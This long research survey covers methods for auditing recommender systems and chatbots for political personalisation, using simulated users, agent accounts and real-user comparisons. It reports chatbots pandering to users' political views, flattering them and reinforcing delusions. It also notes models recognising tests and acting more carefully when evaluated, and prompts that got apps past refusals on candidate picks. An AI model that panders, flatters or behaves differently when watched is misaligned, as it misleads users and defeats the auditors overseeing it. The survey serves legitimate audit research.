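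A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's preferences change. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of someone who had always watched centrist content, regardless of the length of the earlier history. The homepage adapted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. The same test could directly measure how strongly an assistant with memory locks in a user's earlier views. An auditor would have a simulated user change its mind and count how many conversations pass before the answers reflect the new view.

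However, the subtraction doesn't remove all of the algorithm's influence. The videos that the real people watched already included some that YouTube had recommended. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, the method would count that taste as the person's own choice. It measures which way YouTube pushes over the next 60 videos, but not whether earlier recommendations created the preference it starts from, which is the more important question for drift.

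Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and can't rule out that YouTube would react differently to viewing at a normal pace. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, and they ran their bots in early 2023, so the results don't contradict complaints about the earlier algorithm.

### Language-model agents on X

A replayed history can't react to what the platform shows, and a bot that follows a rule, such as picking every video at random, doesn't react as a person would. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model make the choices instead. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election.

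The accounts shared 14 personas. Each persona had an age, gender, race, education and home city drawn from census data, plus one of nine political types that the Pew Research Center uses to classify Americans, such as "Populist Right" or "Establishment Liberals". For every post in its feed, an account sent the text and the persona description to GPT-4o, which chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes. Half the sessions used the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and half used the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order.

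The design also separates what a user *does* from what the platform can see about who they *are*. In an ordinary bot audit, a "young user" declares a young age and also behaves as the researchers think young people behave, so a difference in its feed could come from either. Morosini and colleagues gave all 80 accounts of a persona the same description, so they all chose by the same rule. Twenty accounts had a matching profile, and the other 60 had one detail changed: 20 had a different birth date, 20 a display name suggesting another gender, and 20 an internet address in another place. The effect of a profile detail is then

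effect = average feed content with the changed profile − average feed content with the original profile

calculated separately for each persona.

The clearest results came from comparing the For You feed with the Following feed. The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in For You than in Following. An asterisk marks a figure that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

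| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |

These are relative changes, so the 39.2% increase in toxic posts raises their share of the feed from 3.9% to about 5.4%. The two feeds also draw on different posts, because For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The figures therefore measure the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of ranking.

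The row for right-leaning posts shows a weakness in audits that compare personas only with each other. X's algorithm increased those posts by 22.3% for left-leaning personas and 24.5% for right-leaning ones. An auditor who compared only the two groups would have found a difference of about 2 percentage points and concluded that the algorithm had little effect. The researchers could detect the increase only because they had the chronological feed as a baseline. An assistant that pushed all its users toward its owner's view would also pass a persona comparison, and assistants have no chronological feed to use as a baseline.

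Even with a baseline, a lean that applies to all users may only mean that one side's posts are more popular. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* tests for this. After its bots' feeds showed a Republican skew, the researchers built models to predict what TikTok would recommend based only on engagement, using plays, likes, shares, comments and each channel's follower count. They then compared the predicted skew with the skew in the bots' feeds. If the feeds lean further than engagement predicts, popularity can't be the whole explanation. The test is imperfect because a video's likes partly depend on how often TikTok recommended it.

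On X, changing the profile details had little effect on average. Of 18 average effects, two were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correcting for the number of tests. But the effects differed between personas. Of 252 effects for individual personas, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance, and joint tests rejected the hypothesis that profile details made no difference to any persona. The same profile change could increase left-leaning posts for one persona and reduce them for another. Morosini and colleagues treat this part as exploratory, which seems right with only 20 accounts in each group. Still, the results suggest that an audit with one liberal and one conservative persona could easily miss an effect, or find one that doesn't generalise.

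All the accounts were new, and the period was unusually political. The agents were also instructed to do something active at least once every five posts, which many people scrolling through X would not do.

### Political personas in conversation with chatbots

In the preprint *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek write the user's side of conversations with ChatGPT and with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. They call these simulated users "confederates", after the actors who pose as participants in psychology experiments. The conversations took place in January and February 2026, and the ChatGPT model was GPT-4o, which was already old by then.

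The simulated users had five personas: a right-wing populist, a mainstream conservative, a centrist, a mainstream liberal and an anti-establishment progressive. Each persona came in three tones (confrontational, curious and sympathetic), and the researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times. The simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety in random order. They never stated their ideology but argued for positions that made it fairly obvious. For instance, the mainstream conservative argued that voter ID is a reasonable safeguard, and the mainstream liberal argued that many election integrity laws suppress votes.

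Because the confederate is also a language model, it may adopt the chatbot's view, and the two then end in agreement even though the chatbot's view hasn't changed. To check for this, Bisbee and colleagues had GPT-4o read the full conversations and judge whether each confederate had kept its position. In most combinations of persona, tone and topic, it had done so in more than 85% of conversations. The curious centrist did worst when discussing elections, abandoning its position in 11% of conversations. GPT-4o could also usually identify a confederate's broad political camp from its opening message, though it often confused the two conservative personas.

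#### Agreement

Each confederate had instructions to try to persuade the chatbot, and to end the conversation with one codeword if it succeeded and another if it decided it never would. According to the abstract of *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved toward endorsing the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. In the supplement's breakdown by persona and tone, the rates vary more widely, from 50% to 98%, and those for the centrist persona range from 55% to 76%.

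This is the study's most striking number, but probably its weakest evidence. The confederate judges its own success, and a model told to be persuasive may overstate that success. Many of the positions are also compatible. An assistant could, without changing its view, agree with both the populist's argument that people have a right to question official medical claims and the mainstream liberal's argument that doctors and regulators should determine whether vaccines are safe.

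The abstract also reports that pandering was strongest with extreme and confrontational personas. For four of the five personas, though, confrontational confederates declared agreement less often than those with either of the other tones. Angry confederates may be harder to satisfy, but the claim about tone depends on which measure one uses.

#### Similar wording, and how fast it appears

Another measure compares the meaning of each message with the meaning of the chatbot's reply. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, and the *cosine similarity* of two lists is close to 1 when the texts are about the same things in similar terms. The researchers also paired messages with replies from other conversations by the same persona on the same topic. Real pairs were more similar than these shuffled pairs, and the researchers interpreted the difference as the chatbot aligning itself with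 the user.

But any relevant reply should pass this test. If a user writes about postal ballots and the chatbot rebuts the claim, the rebuttal will resemble the user's message more than a reply about voting machines. The comparison controls for similarity due to the topic and the persona, but not for the similarity between any message and a direct reply to it.

According to the abstract, pandering emerges rapidly. In the supplement, average similarity for the different personas and tones lay between 0.70 and 0.79. It rose by 0.0016 with each further round of conversation, or about 0.016 over ten rounds. Most of the change came from the right-wing populist persona, whose messages started out furthest from the chatbot's replies and converged quickly.

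Bisbee and colleagues used the random order of the topics to test whether the effect persisted from one subject to the next. Similarity rose by 0.0055 for each place later in the order, so a topic scored about 0.011 higher when it came third than when it came first. In a cleaner test, which used only the opening exchange on each topic, before a new argument had time to develop, similarity rose by 0.010 per place, but the rise was significant only at the 10% level. This is some evidence that a persona's politics carried over slightly between unrelated topics. The researchers describe the convergence as modest.

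#### Identical questions at the end

In the most convincing test, every persona asked the chatbot the same six questions, in the same words, after its debate and in the same session. For three of them, the chatbot had to rate its confidence, from 0 to 100, that global warming is man-made, that the 2020 elections were secure, and that vaccines don't cause autism. The other three were meant to be answered in prose.

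One of those questions was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" in roughly 60–70% of answers to the right-wing populist and over 85% of answers to centrists and liberals. Grok's rate ranged from about 65% for the populist to about 75% for the liberals. The remaining answers were typically softer but not false. For example, the assistant might acknowledge "concerns" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence, or say that there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud.

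ChatGPT said almost every time that vaccines do not do more harm than good, whoever was asking, and Grok nearly always said the same. ChatGPT's account of what causes global warming didn't vary with the persona either. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt their answers when a question leaves room to hedge and stick to the consensus when hedging would look like misinformation. The numerical ratings varied more. Grok's confidence depended on the persona for all three facts, and the differences were starker when the researchers counted only answers of exactly 100. It isn't clear how much it would matter to a reader whether a chatbot is 95% or 100% sure.

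#### News, books and restaurants

The chatbots also recommended different reading to different personas. When Grok recommended news outlets that the ratings service AllSides places on the left, 60% of the recommendations went to the progressive persona and 3% to the right-wing populist. For outlets on the right, 52% went to the populist and 2% to the progressive.

The researchers classified by political leaning 61 authors who together made up about half of the book recommendations. Grok made 98% of its recommendations of Naomi Klein to the progressive, and recommended Thomas Piketty only to the progressive. ChatGPT spread left-wing authors more evenly, with 29% of their recommendations going to the progressive and 14% to the populist. It recommended right-wing authors less often, and over half of those recommendations went to the populist. Both systems recommended George Orwell, whom the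 researchers counted as a centrist, mostly to the populist. Restaurant recommendations also varied, with the progressive receiving 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations of health-food and vegan places, compared with 20% under an even split among the five personas.

A good bookseller might also recommend Naomi Klein to someone who has just spent an hour attacking corporate power, because that person would probably enjoy her books. These results show that the systems infer users' tastes from their politics, but they aren't evidence of an attempt to change users. Any effect of such recommendations on opinion may be to keep people's views where they are, which would still be an induced shift for someone whose views would otherwise have changed.

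The confederates also made their politics clearer and more consistent than most people do, which gives a chatbot more to adapt to, so Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound on what happens in ordinary use. Checking this would require comparing real users with simulated ones in the same test.

### Partisan wording in real conversations

Bisbee and colleagues also looked for a similar pattern among real people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. It includes about 838,000 conversations in English, from people who used ChatGPT through a free website and agreed to let researchers keep the logs. A search of several hundred thousand conversations found only 39 people who called themselves liberal and three who called themselves conservative.

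The researchers therefore used vocabulary as a stand-in. They compiled 60 pairs of terms that liberals and conservatives tend to use differently, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", or "death tax" and "estate tax". They scored each user's wording and ChatGPT's replies from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). They left out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular viewpoint, since writing a conservative essay on request isn't pandering.

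Across 7,674 political conversations, a 1-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's. This figure stayed the same after accounting for the topic, the user's country and the version of ChatGPT. Users who wrote mainly in liberal terms never received replies mainly in conservative terms, and the reverse happened only a handful of times.

The result shows that, outside the laboratory, ChatGPT tends to repeat a user's political vocabulary. It is less clear whether this repetition reflects any judgement about the user's politics. If someone asks how the estate tax works, the natural answer uses the words "estate tax". Some of the pairs the researchers contrast also name different things. People who ask about "voter fraud" want different information from people who ask about "voter suppression", even though both questions are about elections.

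The association was stronger, at 0.42, when the researchers compared conversations by the same user. Many of those users switched between liberal and conservative wording from one conversation to the next, and ChatGPT's wording changed with theirs. This is further evidence that ChatGPT was simply echoing the wording of each conversation, and there is little sign that it had a settled picture of the user. Echoing could still matter, because the name someone uses for a tax or a group of migrants implies an argument, and a reply that repeats the name leaves that argument unchallenged. But the effect would build up little over months unless the assistant could also remember earlier conversations.

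### Planting politics in ChatGPT's memory

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested what ChatGPT does with political views stored from earlier sessions. They wrote four short statements for a persona with typical Republican views and reversed them for one with typical Democratic views. For example, "I prioritize gun rights over gun control" became "I prioritize gun control over gun rights". The other statements covered abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. A third persona was blank, and none of the three named a party.

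The researchers gave ChatGPT the statements in two ways: through the "custom instructions" box, where users can write things they want ChatGPT to take into account in every conversation, and through its memory, which automatically selects what to keep. Each persona then asked eight questions about other subjects, always in a new session, so that any difference had to come from the stored information.

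The answers followed the persona's politics by both routes. Answers for the Republican persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while those for the Democratic persona mentioned "democracy" and "global". The researchers also compared answers by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The blank persona's answers were closest to those for the Democratic persona with custom instructions. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu take this as support for earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left by default. The result also implies that the Republican statements changed the answers more, so auditors can't assume that opposite personas will have equal and opposite effects.

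The researchers had difficulty getting ChatGPT to store the views in memory. It stored nothing when they repeated the statements ten times, so they tried discussing each subject with it, answering its questions and giving reasons. ChatGPT stored the Democratic persona's view on abortion after eight messages, then stored the views on diversity programmes and gun control at the first mention. For the Republican persona, the researchers began with gun rights, and ChatGPT had stored nothing after 11 messages.

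The researchers covered the subjects in a different order, so this result doesn't show that ChatGPT's memory favours Democrats. But it illustrates how hard it is to create matched users in a product that automatically selects what to store. When ChatGPT stored the view on abortion, it wrote a summary that included points from the discussion about sex education and about men in power making decisions for women. As a result, the two personas differed by more than the four reversed statements. Each memory persona also had only one account, so anything peculiar to that account's memories would look like an effect of politics. The Princeton audit on the CITP Blog avoided planting memories by using accounts in which people had accumulated their own.

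Custom instructions are much easier to match than memory, since the auditor controls every word, and in this study the two had similar effects. They are a reasonable way to test whether an assistant adapts to a view it has been given, but they can't show how often it would have picked up that view from ordinary conversation.

### Users with no opinions to change

All these audits depend on simulated users whose views do not change. The control bots on YouTube replayed a fixed list of videos. On X, each agent kept the same persona description throughout, whatever appeared in its feed. In *AI Pandering*, a confederate that changed its mind counted as a fault in the experiment. If the simulated users' views had drifted, the auditors could not have separated the system's effect from the users' own changes.

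Because of the same feature, these audits measure only the pressure a system applies. How far that pressure moves people depends on whether they notice a softened answer, believe it, care about the subject or read other sources. A hedge about election fraud might influence someone who is undecided but not someone who made up their mind years ago. Real users also change their questions in response to the answers they get. Someone who finds an assistant too agreeable may start asking for counterarguments, and the later answers would then be unlike any in the audit.

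An audit with simulated users can be more conclusive when it finds no difference in the assistant's answers than when it finds one. If an assistant gives the same answers to users with very different histories, those answers can't be making the users' opinions and preferences diverge by treating them differently. This conclusion holds only for the questions and histories the auditor tried, and the assistant could still be shifting everyone's views in the same direction.

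When an audit with simulated users finds a difference in a system's output, researchers still need real people to learn how that difference affects users. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments that changed the recommendations on a YouTube-like site. Participants watched up to five videos, choosing each new one from four suggestions. The slanted algorithm suggested three videos that took the same side as the one just watched, and the balanced algorithm suggested two. A bot would have recorded this difference, but the effects on participants' polarisation were limited, at least over a single session.

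## How closely simulated users match real ones

The results of an audit with simulated users apply to real people only if the assistant would treat both roughly the same way. Researchers have tested this by asking real and simulated accounts the same questions, and by comparing how real and simulated users behave in conversation.

### Answers to the same questions

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test, in which 800 participants pasted prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. Nine of the 13 prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants, credit cards and university courses. The other four were multiple-choice science questions and simple moral judgements, and none of the prompts was about politics.

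The researchers put the same prompts to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through an API. They did this first with no user information at all, and then with three kinds of simulated user:

- The random-history user had an unrelated conversation from the WildChat logs placed before the question.
- The retrieved-history user had a WildChat conversation on a subject close to the question.
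- The profile user had a short written description, such as "a mayor committed to improving public health infrastructure", followed by five personal facts.

To measure variety, the researchers took 100 responses from each group, which gave 500 recommendations per question. They counted how many were distinct, how often the five most popular came up, and how evenly the recommendations were spread (their entropy). Real accounts gave more varied recommendations than the bare models on all nine questions. The bare models recommended Patagonia 91% of the time and real accounts 37%. The figures for Tesla were similar, at 93% and 35%. Both kinds of simulated history also produced less variety than real accounts. Only the written profiles produced at least as much variety as real accounts, and they often produced more.

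An auditor who simulates users with borrowed histories will therefore probably underestimate how much an assistant's answers differ between people. This weakens any finding of no difference, since the simulated histories may not have triggered the personalisation that real accounts do. An auditor who uses written profiles could instead overestimate the difference.

Matching the variety of real answers is also much easier than matching their content. If real accounts recommended ten companies equally often, and simulated accounts recommended ten others equally often, the two groups would get identical scores on all three measures. Wang and colleagues accept that profiles would need to match the real distribution of answers too. They built the profiles by joining lines from two separate collections, so the same person could be both a serving mayor and retired. Odd combinations like this may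 produce variety that no real group of users would.

The real accounts were also an imperfect benchmark. The researchers told ChatGPT users in the survey to switch memory on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions, so some accounts were probably more personalised than usual. Of the 1,606 people who started, about half dropped out, some because they didn't want to log in to a chatbot. The researchers checked 32 working links to participants' conversations and found that four contained earlier messages, although participants were supposed to start a new chat for each question.

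### How simulated users talk

A language model that plays the user in a longer conversation needs realistic behaviour as well as a realistic history. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took about 1,000 real conversations in which someone worked on a single task for at least four turns. They summarised each task in a phrase, such as creating a résumé for an accounts job, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. They compared real and simulated users on eight features, including length, emotion, feedback and personal disclosure.

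Real people wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when its instructions described it only as a human user, and 2,102 when they gave it a persona suited to the task. It wrote this much despite a reminder in the prompt that people tend to be lazy about typing. The simulated users also praised the assistant far more often than real people did, and volunteered more about their relationships, past activities and plans.

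Giving the simulators a more detailed persona widened the gap between what simulated and real users disclose. On a scale where 0 means that both disclose the same kinds of information, GPT-5.2 scored 58.0 with the generic description and 91.5 with the persona. The other two models tested both ways also scored higher with the persona. Political audits usually rely on personas, which is another reason to expect that these audits overestimate how much an assistant tailors its answers to ordinary people.

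UserLM, a simulator trained on real users' messages, came closer on most features, but its vocabulary was much narrower than that of real users. UserLM also had an advantage because its training data came from one of the collections Liu and colleagues used for the test. Simulators generally matched real users' knowledge more closely in conversations about job applications than in those about health or government. That is discouraging for audits of political opinion, though the test included only 50 conversations about government.

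Simulated users can also make an assistant look more competent than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with humans and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators supplied all the relevant details at once and tolerated mistakes. An audit would also miss some failures if its simulated users all wrote standard, tidy English. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found that Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, gave worse answers to prompts in minoritised English dialects, and that typos made the problem worse.

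### Simulated twins of real people

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models each. They then had GPT-4o simulate each participant in the same experiment, using the person's demographics and their written statements about their values and how they wanted AI to behave. Another language model scored the users' messages from 1 to 10.

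| Trait of the user's messages | Real people | Simulated twins |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or agreeing with the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a companion | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating phrases from the persona description | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Writing naturally | 7.28 | 2.27 |

The assistants' replies to the twins also scored 0.41 points higher for sycophancy and 1.25 points higher for being opinionated than their replies to real people. An audit that counted sycophantic or opinionated replies to simulated users would therefore overestimate how many real users receive.

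Simulated users may lead an audit to underestimate how much flattery grows over a conversation. When a real user became more flattering, the assistant tended to become more flattering in its next reply (a coefficient of 0.151), and flattery from the assistant predicted slightly more from the user (0.057). With simulated users the first coefficient was negative (−0.084), meaning the assistant tended to become less flattering when the user became more so. These associations don't prove that one side's flattery caused the other's, but they suggest that an audit could overestimate the average amount of flattery and still miss a spiral in which user and assistant encourage each other, which matters more for drift.

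Simulated users also avoided some subjects that an auditor of opinions would care about. When participants had to raise something controversial, only real people brought up topics such as abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. The twins tended to choose universal basic income and remote work as topics. Auditors can avoid this problem by assigning the topics themselves.

The twins were better at predicting averages than individuals. Overall, they ranked the four models in the same order as real people did, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of scores, though four models is very few for a correlation. They picked the same favourite as their real counterpart in only 32.3% of trials, when guessing would give 25%. Real people's ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. Simulated users might therefore be good enough to show which of two assistants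 people generally prefer, but not to predict which people would prefer which assistant, which is closer to what an audit of personalisation needs.

GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues say that their way of instructing it was fairly simple. Newer simulators may do better.

### Disagreeing with the assistant

An assistant's ability to shift someone's opinion depends partly on how the person responds when it disagrees with them. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested whether newer simulators respond as real users do. Huang searched WildChat for replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, then compared the user's real next message with one a simulator wrote from the same point in the conversation. Huang counted it as pushback when the real or simulated user doubted or rejected what the assistant had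 said, or insisted on their own position.

When they replied, real users pushed back after 20.5% of the assistant's challenges and 8.2% of its endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT model called Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each. An auditor who checked only the overall rate of pushback might have thought Luna somewhat argumentative but usable, and missed that it pushed back just as often when the assistant agreed with it.

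Luna's pushback depended much more on whether the assistant was right, as judged by another language model:

| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct claim by the user | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect claim by the user | 12.2% | 58.1% |

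In the last row, Luna often argued against the position it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the user claimed that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the reasoning. The real user repeated the claim, while Luna explained what was wrong with it.

This would bias an audit in the assistant's favour. If an assistant flatters people's false beliefs, real users will mostly keep believing them, but a simulated user like Luna may correct itself. If an assistant disputes something true, the simulated user will resist about twice as often as a real one, which makes people look harder to mislead than they are. Many political disagreements are about values rather than facts, and Huang didn't test those separately.

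The result varied between simulators. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the real difference in how often users pushed back after challenges and after endorsements, but both pushed back far too often overall. Sonnet did so after half of all challenges. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate closer to theirs but did not make it respond to disagreement as they did.

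The exact figures are uncertain. After a challenge, Luna often wrote something like "I meant...", which the main analysis didn't count as pushback. In about half of these messages, Luna seemed to be insisting on its original point in other words, and counting them would shrink the gap between Luna and real users from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8. Language models did all the labelling, and one alternative judge found almost no gap in a sample of 100 conversations. The model that judged correctness came from the same family as Luna, so the two may share mistakes. When Huang had a Claude model relabel about 150 of the challenges, Luna still pushed back twice as often against incorrect challenges as against correct ones, but so did real users.

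### Changing their minds

An auditor could measure drift directly by letting simulated users talk to an assistant for a simulated year if those users changed their minds as people do, but the evidence so far suggests that they don't. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people on online arguments in which the original poster had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. Models and people agreed about the strongest signs of a persuasive reply, but models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A simulated audit might therefore underestimate the drift caused by an assistant that appeals to sympathy or fear, and overestimate the drift caused by one that cites many experts.

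In the same study, every model was also more resistant to persuasion when it had to judge the exchange as an outside observer instead of playing the person being persuaded. An auditor could therefore measure more or less drift in the same conversations by changing the point of view in the simulator's instructions.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, in which 391 people gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs before and after reading comments on the topic. Each person had a simulated counterpart that was given the same comments, along with the person's starting opinion, personality and familiarity with the topic. On average, the real participants moved only slightly, toward more balanced positions. The models struggled to reproduce these changes, even though they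 had far more information about each person than most auditors would have.

### Testing the API instead of the product

Most audits with simulated users reach the model through an API because it is cheaper and easier to automate than the consumer product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent identical questions to the API and the product within seconds of each other, using new chats with memory switched off. On average, the API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate. Repeated API answers also agreed with each other more often, by 2.1 points.

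Since memory was off, personalisation from past chats can't explain these gaps. The researchers tried to reproduce the product's behaviour by adding publicly circulated copies of its built-in instructions and changing the API's settings, but neither reliably closed the gaps. They couldn't confirm that the product and the API were running the same version of each model.

The difference in consistency is a particular problem for audits of personalisation. If answers vary more in the product than through the API, a noise floor measured through the API will be too low. An auditor who compared real accounts with it would mistake some of the product's ordinary variation for personalisation.

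The gap between API and product can go in either direction, so there is no simple correction. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which a language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and reversed, so testing through the API would overstate the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and human graders agreed only moderately about what counted as bad behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues also found that one API model's behaviour reversed completely between tests two months apart, so a comparison between API and product can quickly go out of date.

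### When a conversation looks like a test

If a model recognises that it is being tested and becomes more careful, an audit will understate the slant or flattery that ordinary users encounter. More realistic tests seem to reduce this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional hand-written tests with simulations of ordinary use. On three measures of how often GPT-5.2 took a conversation for a test, the rate in the simulations was within 2.6 times the rate in real use. The rate in traditional alignment tests was much further from the rate in real use.

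If an assistant recognizes that a user is simulated, an audit that follows it over time could also show a false trend. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes AI characters that answered a series of test questions in one conversation and increasingly showed awareness of the test. Each question was asked only once per character, so this is an illustration rather than a measurement. If a simulated user's tenth conversation looks more like a test than its first, the assistant might seem to become more balanced when it has only become more likely to recognize the test. A difference in how the assistant responds to two political personas could have the same cause if one persona looks more artificial.

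### What an audit should report

Many of these problems can be checked, and a simulated-user audit would be easier to believe if it reported the following:

- whether it tested the product or the API, on which dates and with which memory settings, and how the results compare when the auditor repeats part of the audit through the other route
- which model played the users, its full instructions, and whether a simulator from another company gives the same result
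- how the simulated users' length, disclosure and flattery compare with those of real users on similar tasks
- whether the simulated users react differently when the assistant agrees and disagrees with them, and by how much real users do
- the noise floor in the product itself
- how often the assistant appeared to recognise a test, given separately for each persona and each stage of the audit

The most informative addition would be a comparison with real accounts. Suppose an assistant's answers about a carbon tax differ by 0.6 points between simulated liberals and conservatives, on a scale from −3 to +3. The auditor asks the same question through the accounts of 400 real liberals and 400 real conservatives and finds a difference of 0.2. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the real difference is about 0.07. The assistant treats the two real groups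 differently, but by about a third as much as in the simulation. With only 100 people in each group, the standard error would be 0.14, and the auditor couldn't rule out a difference of zero.

Calibrating an audit takes more than one question, because the simulation might exaggerate the difference on carbon taxes and understate it on immigration. The auditor could compare simulated and real differences on ten questions, work out a correction from five of them, and check whether it brings the simulated differences close to the real ones on the other five. If it does, the auditor can place some trust in simulated results on similar questions that nobody has put to real accounts.

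Real liberals and conservatives also differ in age, location and interests, so this comparison tests the size of the simulated difference but doesn't show that politics caused it. Researchers could match users more closely by copying a volunteer's stored memories into a simulated account, then comparing its answers with those from the volunteer's own account. This seems practical, since Wang and colleagues offered participants an extra 40 cents to share their ChatGPT memories.

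People who agree to share their memories may not be typical users. Wang and colleagues ask companies to give researchers anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones with a similar distribution. Auditors could then depend less on volunteers, but with synthetic profiles they would rely on the company they are auditing to describe its users.

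## Comparing answers inside real users' accounts

Auditors can ask their questions through real users' accounts instead of imitating users. Each account holds whatever the assistant has stored about its owner over months, so auditors don't have to guess what a realistic history looks like. They also test the consumer product this way, and its answers can be very different from the API's.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reported that Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used APIs to ask two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterms. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92%. When Convovo asked the ChatGPT and Grok apps the same question, both declined to choose. OpenAI objected that the API doesn't reflect what people experience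 in ChatGPT. Parikh said that simple prompts could get past the apps' refusals and produced largely the same choices. The forced choices may show how the models lean, but not what ordinary voters saw.

### Asking the same question four times

ChatGPT lets users turn its memory on and off, so auditors can ask a question through someone's account with memory on, then ask it again with memory off. Because both answers come from the same account, differences between people, such as age or home state, can't explain a gap between the answers. Auditors need at least two answers in each setting to measure the noise floor, which is how much answers vary when the setting stays the same.

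In an invented example, a Democrat asks about a carbon tax, and a rater scores the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The two answers with memory on score −2 and −1.5, and the two with memory off score −1 and −0.5. The auditor can calculate two things:

personalisation gap = average difference between a memory-on answer and a memory-off answer − average difference between two memory-off answers

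lean toward the user = how far the average memory-on answer lies from the average memory-off answer, in the direction of the user's own party

Pairing each memory-on answer with each memory-off answer gives differences of 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 1, which average 1 point. The two memory-off answers differ by 0.5 points. Subtracting this noise floor from the average leaves a personalisation gap of 0.5 points. The average answer moved from −0.75 with memory off to −1.75 with memory on, so the lean toward the user is 1 point.

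The gap counts differences in either direction, so it can be positive even if memory only makes the answers more erratic. If ratings follow a bell curve and memory increases their spread by 20%, the gap will be about 0.12 of the original spread, although nobody's average answer has moved. The auditor can check for a change in spread by comparing the two memory-on answers with each other. The gap is also insensitive to small, steady shifts, because ordinary variation between answers hides them. If memory didn't change the spread, it would have to shift everyone's answers by about 0.65 of that spread to produce the same gap. The two measures therefore need separate interpretations, even when their values are similar.

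Four answers also give only a very rough estimate of the shift for any one user. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated shift for one user on one question has a standard error of 1 point. Averaging over 160 users reduces the standard error to 0.08, and asking several questions reduces it further. To get a standard error of 0.05 for a single user, the auditor would need about 800 answers in each setting.

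Turning memory off doesn't make the user anonymous. According to the CITP Blog, models often still have access to the person's full name, approximate location and data about how they use the product. If ChatGPT adapts its answers to a name, it will do so with memory on or off, so comparing the two settings won't reveal the effect. The audit's own questions could also end up in memory and affect later answers, so it would be sensible to delete each test conversation before starting the next.

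### The Princeton election audit

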